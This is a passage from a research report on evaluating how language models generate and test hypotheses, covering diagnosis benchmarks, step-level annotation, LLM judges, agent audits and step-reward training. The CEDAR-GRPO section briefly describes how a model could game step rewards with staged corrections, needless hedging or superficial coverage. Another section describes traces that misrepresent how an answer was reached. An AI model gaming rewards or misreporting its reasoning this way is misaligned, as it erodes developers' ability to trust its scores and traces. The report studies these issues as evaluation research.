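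Models did fairly well at a different kind of prediction. Before naming the fault, they predicted how the traits would respond to two untested pairs of interventions, and 64% to 92% of their predictions were within 0.10 of the true reading. Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on this task but diagnosed only 35% of the same networks. A model can make such predictions by extrapolating from similar experiments, but to compare two causes it also has to work out what would have happened if a different gene had been stuck. Because a model can predict the system's actual behaviour accurately without being able to do this, an evaluator should test its predictions under each rival hypothesis.

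Qwen 3.5's results are harder to explain. It named the fault unaided in 77% of cases but chose correctly between two causes in only 53%. If it had chosen correctly whenever it could name the fault and guessed otherwise, it would have scored about 88%. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6 would have scored 79% instead of 65%. These estimates are rough, with 43 questions per version, but only GPT-4o beat its estimate and the other six models fell short. One possible reason is that the two-cause version always mentions a look-alike. A model answering the open question may name the true fault without ever considering the look-alike, so its reasoning can seem more complete than it is.

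### A repeat with robot software

The seven models did not include the strongest of late 2026, so it matters whether other researchers find the same pattern. *RoboDx* (2026), published in the same month as the gene-network study, found an even larger gap in diagnosing faults in robot software. Four models had to name the cause of a fault from a fixed set of observations, and they succeeded on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When the prompt also listed what a simulator would return for every possible cause, they succeeded on 89 to 94.

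As in the gene networks, missing evidence was only a small part of the problem. In an earlier test where Opus chose its own checks, it gave 52 wrong answers, and in 46 of them the checks it had already run were enough to single out the true cause.

The researchers also had each model write down its own predictions for every cause before it saw the observations. Having these predictions in the prompt made no detectable difference. Opus was right on 40 tasks with them and 38 without. If the models had been failing because they forgot to compare predictions or had no room to write them, this should have helped. But the predictions themselves were usually wrong when checked against the simulator's output.

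### Proposing a rule and applying it

Researchers had noticed a similar weakness in much older models. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, had GPT-4 infer rules from examples and then apply them to new cases. They also had a conventional program apply the same rules, so any difference in the results came from how the rules were applied.

One dataset, MiniSCAN, consists of commands in made-up words that translate into sequences of colours. The model sees 14 examples and solves a task only if it gets every new command right. GPT-4's rules solved more than 80% of the tasks when the program applied them, but almost none when GPT-4 applied them itself. The drop was smaller for rules that transform lists of numbers. Claude 2, for example, fell from 36.0% to 24.8%.

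Qiu and colleagues describe language models as "phenomenal hypothesis proposers", but part of the performance they measured came from the program. In each round, it tested up to five proposed rules, kept the one that fitted the examples best, and reported that rule's errors so that GPT-4 could revise it. With a single proposal and no revision, the rules solved 46% of the MiniSCAN tasks. On small grid puzzles, even the full procedure solved only 14.6%. Because the program handled validation as well as prediction, the results don't show how well GPT-4 could propose rules unaided.

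Applying a rule is sometimes easier than finding it. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, gave GPT-4-turbo five examples of a linear function, such as f(x) = 20x − 13, and asked for its value at a new point. Accuracy was 30% from the examples alone and 96% when the prompt stated the function. In translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, most models made poor use of a word list and grammar notes. A model that applies a linear function almost perfectly may therefore still struggle to apply a grammar.

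Later work confirms that the weak step varies with the task. In *RuleForge* (2026), a model infers a visual rule from pictures and writes a program to draw new scenes that follow it. For familiar rules, the scenes were correct 79% of the time when the model was given the correct rule and 39% when it used the rule it had inferred. For new combinations of rules, the figures were 50% and 21%. In both cases, the model succeeded about half as often with its own rule, so inferring rules was a major weakness. But for new combinations, half the scenes were wrong even with the correct rule, so the model had trouble applying rules too.

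Long inputs can also make a simple rule hard to follow. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to scan from left to right and change its answer to "false" at the first counterexample. This instruction helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer.

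That model dates from 2024, but some 2026 models show a related gap. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini scored higher at answering questions about a rule than at acting on it, by about 10 points in one family of tasks and about 27 points in another. Other models acted with some success but could state almost none of the rule. The researchers attribute this to copying from earlier parts of the game.

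### Noticing a change without naming it

In the gene networks, supplying only the causes helped most models only a little, but other tests suggest that finding the cause can be a serious obstacle. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces a test called Elenchos, which gives a model a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for describing computation), and a second version whose rules may have changed. The model has to detect whether any rules changed and, if so, identify them.

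Models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify how. For example, if a calculator returns 6 for 2 + 3, that one answer shows it is faulty, but the plus key could be multiplying the numbers or adding an extra 1. Identifying the fault requires a hypothesis that fits all the answers, so if the calculator then returns 6 for 4 + 1, multiplication is ruled out.

When several changes interacted, models often found only some of them. Giving the models more time to reason improved their results modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues describe this finding as preliminary.

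In this report's terms, recognising a change means rejecting the hypothesis that the rules are the same, and naming the change requires generation. If a model does worse at naming the change, that does not by itself show that generation is the weak step. Lucky guesses raise scores on the yes-or-no question of whether a system has changed. A model also has to predict what a proposed change would do before it can tell whether the change fits, so it might think of the right rule and discard it because it calculated the consequences wrongly.

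The substitution procedure could separate these possibilities. The evaluator would first supply a short list of possible changes, including the true one, and then add the output each change would produce. If accuracy recovered with the list alone, after correcting for guessing, the models had probably failed to think of the right change. If it recovered only after the outputs were added, they had probably failed to predict those outputs, as in the gene networks.

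### Limits of the procedure

The hypotheses an evaluator supplies differ from the ones a model would propose. In the gene-network questions, each pair of hypotheses included the true fault, but a model investigating alone may be comparing two false hypotheses. The questions assigned the models a current hypothesis in a single line, and the models readily gave it up when the evidence contradicted it. A model that has run 20 experiments to build a case for one gene may be more reluctant to abandon it. An evaluator could make the test more realistic by pairing the true fault with the wrong diagnosis the model gave in its own session.

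Supplying part of the answer, such as a table of predictions, also makes the prompt longer and shows the model what comparison to make, so accuracy might improve even if the model could already predict well. The evaluator can control for this with a table that has the same layout but unreliable contents. The *RoboDx* run with the models' own predictions is close to such a control. Since those predictions did not help, the improvement with the simulator's output probably came from the correct values, not the format.

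Changing the prompt to supply a step can also hide an improvement. When Liu, Neubig and Andreas tested GPT-4-turbo on a made-up language of colour words, it did better with rules it had inferred than with the correct grammar, although its own rules were not always right. The correct grammar may have been in a form that was hard for the model to use. So if accuracy doesn't recover after the evaluator supplies a step, the model may still have been failing at that step.

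Finally, the evaluator needs to know the correct output of every step they supply. Simulators make this easy because they can calculate what any fault would produce. For a patient with an unexplained fever, a physician can say roughly what a blood test would show for each disease, but nobody can calculate it exactly. Experts could write such predictions for a small set of well-understood cases, but their disagreements would limit the precision of the results.

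The evaluator also has to check that the evidence identifies the right answer. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) criticises earlier tests of rule inference for not verifying this. *RoboDx* uses exact inference from the simulator's output to determine whether the checks a model ran were sufficient. The same calculation gives the highest score any reasoner could achieve without guessing.

Where substitution isn't possible, researchers can read failed attempts and judge what went wrong. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) assigned each of 50 failed runs to the one missing ability that could most plausibly have changed the outcome. Claude Opus 4.7 failed eight runs because it didn't design discriminating experiments, and GPT-5.5 failed one for that reason. These judgments are informed guesses about what would have happened if the model had done one step correctly. In a simulated world, an evaluator can test such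 a guess by supplying the missing experiment and running the case again.

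## Annotating the reasoning between evidence and verdict

Readers can more easily judge where a model's attempt went wrong if they know in advance which steps to look for. He and Chen propose that benchmark datasets record the steps people take when they validate a hypothesis, including the common-sense knowledge they recall. Evaluators would then check whether a model's reasoning is consistent with that knowledge, rather than how closely it resembles a reference answer.

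One of their examples shows why background knowledge needs its own entry. Neil wanted to see the mountains of Asia, and later he loved being so close to the mountains in Nepal. One candidate explanation is that he took a trip to see the Rocky Mountains instead. To reject it, a reader has to know that Nepal is in Asia and the Rockies are in North America, which the text doesn't state. A model that rejects it may have used this knowledge, or it may have only reacted to the odd word "instead".

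### What to record

He and Chen don't specify a format, but their proposal fits a scheme with six fields.

| Field | What the annotator records | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The observations the reasoner cites | Overlooking the water meter |
| Knowledge | Facts the reasoner brings in from outside the case | Misunderstanding what a meter measures |
| Prediction | What each hypothesis implies for the evidence | Working this out only for the favoured hypothesis |
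| Comparison | Whether each prediction matches the evidence | Counting a result that both hypotheses predict as support for one |
| Verdict | Which hypothesis the evidence favours | Contradicting the comparison |
| Change in confidence | Confidence before and after the evidence | Moving too far, or in the wrong direction |

Annotators should give each step two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether it follows from earlier steps. With a single label, they couldn't distinguish a step that introduces an error from one that reasons correctly from an earlier error. Ling and colleagues' method, which He and Chen describe, would help with the second label. A model numbers all its premises and then lists the smallest set it needs for each new conclusion. With that list, annotators can check a step against a few sentences instead of the whole trace.

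### Two traces with the same verdict

Suppose two reasoners investigate the wet floor. Both start with a confidence of 0.3 that there is a leak, learn that the water meter is running with every tap closed, and end with a confidence of 0.87.

| Field | Sound trace | Flawed trace | Labels for the flawed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The floor is wet, and the meter is running with the taps closed. | The floor is wet, and the meter is running with the taps closed. | True |
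| Knowledge | The meter turns only while water is flowing into the house. | The meter keeps turning for hours after someone draws water. | False |
| Prediction | The meter would probably run if a pipe leaked and be still if someone spilled a glass of water. | The meter would run in both cases. | False, but follows |
| Comparison | The reading matches the leak better than the spill. | The reading matches both, so it favours neither. | False, but follows |
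| Verdict | A leak is now the likelier cause. | A leak is now the likelier cause. | True, but doesn't follow |
| Change in confidence | From 0.3 to 0.87 | From 0.3 to 0.87 | Right size, but doesn't follow |

Neither end-to-end accuracy nor a score for the size of the update can distinguish these traces, because the flawed trace contains two independent mistakes that happen to cancel. The reasoner misunderstands the meter and decides that the reading favours neither cause, but then becomes more confident in the leak anyway. If the meter were still, a reasoner with the same false belief would have no reason to lower its confidence in the leak relative to the spill, although that confidence should fall to 0.08.

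### What existing resources record

Each mystery in True Detective comes with a written solution that explains the steps leading to the culprit. The solution can justify its answer by citing evidence and ruling out other suspects, but its reader has every clue from the start, so it doesn't record how confidence changed with each new clue.

MedCaseReasoning (Wu et al., 2025) is a dataset of medical cases that includes clinicians' written reasons for each diagnosis. According to Salimi and colleagues, its reasoning score measures the share of these reasons that a model mentions, but not whether the rest of what the model writes is valid. A model that listed all five of a clinician's reasons along with five false ones would still score 100%. The clinicians' reasons are good material for the evidence and knowledge fields. But the model receives the whole case at once, so this dataset also supports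 justification more than validation.

*ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels every step of an argument by type of inference. From the introductions of 70 scientific articles, a model must reconstruct the argument for each article's main idea as a tree. A deductive step joins a general rule and a case that falls under it, an inductive step joins a common pattern and a specific observation, and an abductive step joins existing knowledge and a phenomenon that needs explaining. The model may add premises left unstated in the article, so the trees can include the recalled knowledge that He and Chen want.

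On average, only 28% of the steps that ten models produced were valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 41%. Claude Opus 4 covered more of the articles' key concepts, but only 24% of its steps were valid. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the errors were labelling mistakes, because a step that paired incompatible premise types failed automatically.

The labels don't separate proposing a hypothesis from testing it. In the wet-floor case, "leaking pipes wet floors" and "the floor is wet" would form an abduction step whose conclusion is that a pipe is leaking. Later, "a leak makes the meter run" and "the meter is running" would most naturally form another abduction step with the same conclusion. No label would show that the second step tested an existing hypothesis, and the tree has no field for confidence.

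These gaps are common. Salimi and colleagues compared 25 published task formulations and found that only MolQuest, a chemistry test, scores whether a model's confidence is calibrated. Only Black Swan, the video benchmark, scores how a model reassesses a hypothesis against additional evidence.

### Scoring steps when the judge knows the answer

Since few datasets contain annotated steps, researchers often have an LLM judge label the steps a model writes. For AbductionBench, one judge divided each reasoning trace into steps and another scored them. In traces from three models, the second judge labeled 72% of steps "helpful" when the final answer was correct and 19% when it was wrong. The reference explanation was also under consideration in more steps of the successful traces.

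The judge had the reference answer when it made these judgments. A step is helpful if it moves the reasoning towards that answer. For example, a sentence arguing that Justin killed the man in the fitting room is helpful because Justin is the culprit in the answer key. If a model picked a suspect at random and spent 70% of its steps arguing for that person, about 70% of its steps would be helpful when it guessed right and almost none when it guessed wrong, even though it reasoned equally well in both cases. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that these two measures partly restate whether the answer was correct.

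Measures that don't depend on the answer differed much less between successful and failed traces. Successful traces used 72% of the available observations and failed ones 61%. The score for how thoroughly models compared pairs of hypotheses was 0.62 in successful traces and 0.52 in failed ones. The two groups barely differed in whether the model reasoned from evidence towards an explanation (0.70 against 0.69) or in how early it first considered its final answer. The modest differences may partly reflect difficulty, since a long mystery has more details to cover and is also harder to solve.

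Unresolved contradictions may be a better warning sign. Salimi and colleagues compared traces within each dataset and found that these contradictions were more common in failed traces from the first steps onward. Their printed example doesn't quite fit the label, however. In the puzzle about the missing signed book, the model treats a note tucked into chapter 16 as strong evidence against Rusty and never reconsiders it. That inference is unsupported, but no later statement contradicts it. Under the six-field scheme, the annotator would mark the comparison as faulty because the model didn't check whether Uncle Ezra could also have left the note.

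### An audit of scientific agents

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how hypotheses, tests and evidence connect, rather than scoring steps against the right answer. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution or simulating molecules. Their figures on reasoning come from a sample of 626 annotated traces, by the paper's count.

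Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated each trace in two stages. It first labelled parts of the trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, commitments or final answers. It then linked these parts to show, for example, that a test addresses a hypothesis or that evidence contradicts one. It had to support every label and link with a quotation from the trace. In the wet-floor case, "a pipe leaked" is a hypothesis, reading the meter is a test, and the reading is evidence. If no later step uses the reading, the researchers count the trace as a case of ignored evidence.

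The agent ignored evidence in 68% of traces and left hypotheses untested in 53%. Only 26% contained a hypothesis that the agent revised because evidence refuted it, and 7% contained several independent tests of one hypothesis.

A trace counts toward the 68% even if the agent ignored only one result, so traces with more results are more likely to count. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of ignoring each result, independently. Ignored evidence would then appear in 23% of its traces with five results and 64% of those with 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-performing model, also tended to run the most tools, which may help explain why it had the highest share of traces with ignored evidence, at 81%.

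The annotation rules may raise the figure further. They require the annotator to label every tool response as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file was saved, though a scientist would have no reason to use that message again. This may be one reason ignored evidence was more common in tasks that follow a set procedure (82%) than in tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses (60%). The annotator also read only 20 messages at a time, in overlapping windows, and was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about. If an agent used a result 30 messages after obtaining it, the two messages would never appear in the same window.

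The 26% revision rate should be calculated only over traces in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The paper doesn't give the number of such traces, but it reports how often agents left a contradiction unresolved. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41% of traces contained a revision after refutation and 23% contained an unresolved contradiction. For GPT-4o, the figures were 21% and 24%. A trace can contain both, but these agents seem to have revised in more than 26% of the traces where evidence contradicted a hypothesis. Their more serious weakness may be that they ran too few tests that could have contradicted a hypothesis.

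Three experts checked the annotations in 25 traces. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of items and with the model's annotations on 95.7%. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.067, where 0 is chance level. The experts approved nearly everything, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two reviewers who each approved a random 96% of items would agree 92% of the time.

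Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted kappa that allows for this imbalance, which comes to 0.853. But with two labels, the adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1 (2 × 0.926 − 1 = 0.852), so it adds no information to the 92.6%. Experts seldom objected to the model's labels, but the check doesn't show that they could agree on which labels were wrong. It also covered the labels and links the model had produced, while the count of ignored evidence depends on the links the model left out.

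The paper is also inconsistent about some of its results. Its detailed table puts the rate of revision after refutation at 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, but the accompanying text puts it at 4% and 1%. The headline figure of 26% fits the table.

### Having the agent keep the record

Annotators wouldn't have to guess which result changed an agent's verdict if the agent recorded it at the time. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces a system for this, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and a testable prediction. To change the probability, it must attach evidence and record its reasons. It may mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. It can shelve, with an explanation, any hypothesis that it can't test further.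 The log is permanent, so the agent can't later rewrite what it predicted.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions about why certain compounds prefer particular crystal structures in a computer model. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 registered 16 hypotheses and settled or shelved all of them. It gave one hypothesis a probability of 0.35, then attached evidence, lowered the probability to 0.16 and marked the hypothesis as refuted.

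An evaluator can calculate how strong the agent took that evidence to be. The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent treated the result as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. An expert who thinks the evidence was much weaker or stronger can point to a specific error. With an ordinary trace, the expert would first have to work out whether the agent had changed its confidence at all.

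In three runs on the same question, a planning agent without the protocol used 83% of its recorded steps for tests and none for updating beliefs. The agents with the protocol usually followed evidence with an update. But this comparison mostly shows that agents use a belief registry when they have one. The researchers counted an update whenever an agent changed a probability in the registry, which the planning agent didn't have. The planning agent may have revised its beliefs without stating a probability.

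The log is also only as reliable as the agent that keeps it, because the agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies that its own evidence is sound. The thresholds may influence those probabilities, since the agent can close a hypothesis only if it reports a probability that allows it to. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses, or may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough. They suggest that an independent auditor could check the evidence, which the permanent log would make fairly easy.

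Weaker models used the protocol less well. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. The log is direct evidence of this failure, which in the audit could only be inferred from missing links.

### Different routes and unreliable graders

He and Chen note that different reasoning paths can lead to the same conclusion, which makes a single reference trace a poor standard. One person might use the water meter to conclude that a pipe leaked, while another might rely on the fact that nobody had been home to spill anything. GPT-5.6-Luna twice solved a mystery about a stolen baseball base, naming the culprit in its first sentence one time and in its last sentence the other. Both traces relied on the culprit's access to the display case and on the oversized sweater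 that could have hidden the base. An annotator who expected the conclusion to come last would wrongly mark down the trace that began with it.

Checking whether each step is true and follows from the steps it relies on is fairer than requiring a particular order. *ARCHE* takes this approach by having judges assess each step of a tree instead of comparing the tree with a reference. Omissions need separate treatment. The answer "The meter is running, so it's a leak" leaves out the knowledge and the prediction, but most readers can supply them. An evaluator who needs all six fields should ask the model for them instead of counting a short answer as an error.

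Annotators disagree more about the links between steps than about the steps themselves. In the audit, pairs of experts agreed on 92% to 99% of the labels for individual steps and 87% to 96% of the links. Recording background knowledge separately should reduce disagreement about links, because two annotators who disagree about how water meters work can still agree that a prediction follows from the stated belief.

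Mixing in deliberately altered steps would make the agreement figures more informative. If half the steps contain a planted error, annotators who approve everything will miss all the errors, and their agreement will no longer look impressive. The annotators should also label some traces from scratch, because people who only review existing labels may not notice what is missing. In a separate part of the audit, experts labelled 773 traces by hand, but with only one expert per trace, agreement couldn't be measured.

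Planted errors can test LLM judges too. Salimi and colleagues read random samples of their judges' output and revised the prompts, but they didn't evaluate the judges systematically. Li and colleagues used a majority vote of three models, which matched human labels more than 88% of the time. That may be enough for comparing averages, but it is too low for diagnosing a single trace. If a judge is right 88% of the time and its errors are independent, it will label all six steps of the wet-floor trace correctly only 46% of the time. The three judges in *ARCHE* were also among the ten models tested, so each voted on its own trees, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first.

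To test a judge, an evaluator could take traces with sound reasoning, introduce one error into each and measure how often the judge finds it. The evaluator should report the results separately for each field, since a judge may be good at noticing overlooked evidence but bad at checking predictions. The judge shouldn't see the reference verdict, because knowing that a pipe leaked might make the flawed wet-floor trace look better.

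### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A trace can be sound at every step and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The model may have reproduced an answer from its training data and then generated a plausible argument for it.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that written steps affect the answer only in some cases. In *RoboDx*, the models' written predictions made no detectable difference to their diagnoses. But Ríos-García and colleagues started new agent runs from partial records of earlier ones and found that the inherited steps could matter a great deal. When an agent inherited all but the last one or two steps of a failed run, its success rate fell to 12% or less in the two areas of chemistry that required testing hypotheses, but stayed at 40% or higher in a machine-learning task with a set procedure.

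The inherited records contained actions and results as well as reasoning, so the agents may have failed because the earlier run had gathered the wrong evidence. A cleaner test would keep the evidence fixed and change one written reasoning step. In the sound wet-floor trace, an evaluator could change the prediction "a spill would leave the meter still" to "the meter would run either way" and let the model continue. If the model switches its verdict from a leaking pipe to "undetermined", the verdict probably depended on the prediction. It probably didn't if the model still concludes that a pipe leaked, without noticing or correcting the change.

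An evaluator can also change the evidence and have the model write a new trace. A model that really believed that meters run for hours after someone draws water should not become less confident in the leak, relative to the spill, when the meter isn't running. If its confidence in the leak falls to 0.08, the false belief in its first trace probably didn't cause its first answer.

If a trace fails these tests and its argument is still sound, a reader has good reason to accept the verdict, however the model reached it. But an evaluator shouldn't use that trace to predict how the model will handle the next case, and evaluators usually look for the step that went wrong to make that kind of prediction.

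### Rewarding the steps

Once a judge can score steps automatically, developers can use the scores to train models. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) does this with four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Its training method samples four answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. The reward for each answer is

R = (r_cor + r_cov + r_dir) / 3

Here r_cor is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Coverage, r_cov, is the share of details in the observations that the written reasoning connects to the explanation. Directionality, r_dir, is 1 if the reasoning runs from evidence to explanation, 0 if it runs the other way and 0.5 if it is mixed. An LLM judge scores coverage and directionality.

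The trained models improved on all 11 tasks they had not trained on, by 7.4 points on average. Rewarding correctness alone accounted for most of this, and the step rewards added 2.7 points. The largest gain was on a set of murder mysteries, where a small DeepSeek model rose from 26.4% to 57.2%, but rewarding correctness alone raised it to 56.4%. The step rewards helped more on δ-NLI's strengtheners and weakeners, where they added between 1.75 and 5.5 points.

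The directionality reward is flawed because it penalizes hypothesis testing. The judge's instructions give zero to a trace that "presupposes an explanation and checks if it predicts the observations". The sound wet-floor trace does this twice. It starts from a leak and then from a spill, works out what the meter would do in each case, and compares both predictions with the reading. Even with full marks for correctness and coverage, it would get a total reward of 0.67 if the judge gave it zero for directionality, or 0.83 if the judge called it mixed. A trace that explained both observations by a leak and left out what a spill would predict could earn 1.

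The training material contains a direct conflict, because CauseLogics requires this kind of check, from a supposed cause to the phenomenon. The directionality judge scores these answers too, although a note on this dataset instructs it to assess whether the model reasons from the stated evidence towards evaluating the cause.

The reward doesn't seem to have stopped the models from considering alternatives. The DeepSeek model argued against a rival explanation an average of 0.97 times per trace when only correctness was rewarded, and 1.29 times with the full reward. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 0.92 to 1.37 per trace. But both counts could also have risen because the traces became longer. None of the measures records whether the model worked out what each rival predicted.

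It is also unclear how much directionality contributes. In AbductionBench, it barely distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, adding a directionality reward to correctness, without coverage, raised average accuracy by only 0.35 points for one model and 0.16 for another. Adding coverage alone raised it by about half a point. Adding both raised it by 2.2 and 3.5 points, so the two rewards may work better together, but their individual effects are small enough to be noise.

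Training on step scores also makes those scores less useful for evaluation. Coverage rose from 33% to 53% in the DeepSeek model, but an increase is expected when coverage is rewarded. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the judge for training and Gemini 3 Flash to measure the results. Using different judges guards against a model learning the quirks of one, but both applied similar definitions, and the paper acknowledges that the evaluation may be circular. The researchers had already rejected rewards for backtracking and expressing uncertainty because a model could earn them with staged corrections and needless hedging. It could also earn the coverage reward superficially by mentioning every detail and attaching a plausible reason to each.

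Developers who want to improve validation can reward the change in confidence instead. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with the Brier score, and the model's confidence updates became much closer to the right size, though no one had to judge its written steps. Developers could then still use the six-field annotations as an independent check on whether the model's reasoning had improved along with its confidence.
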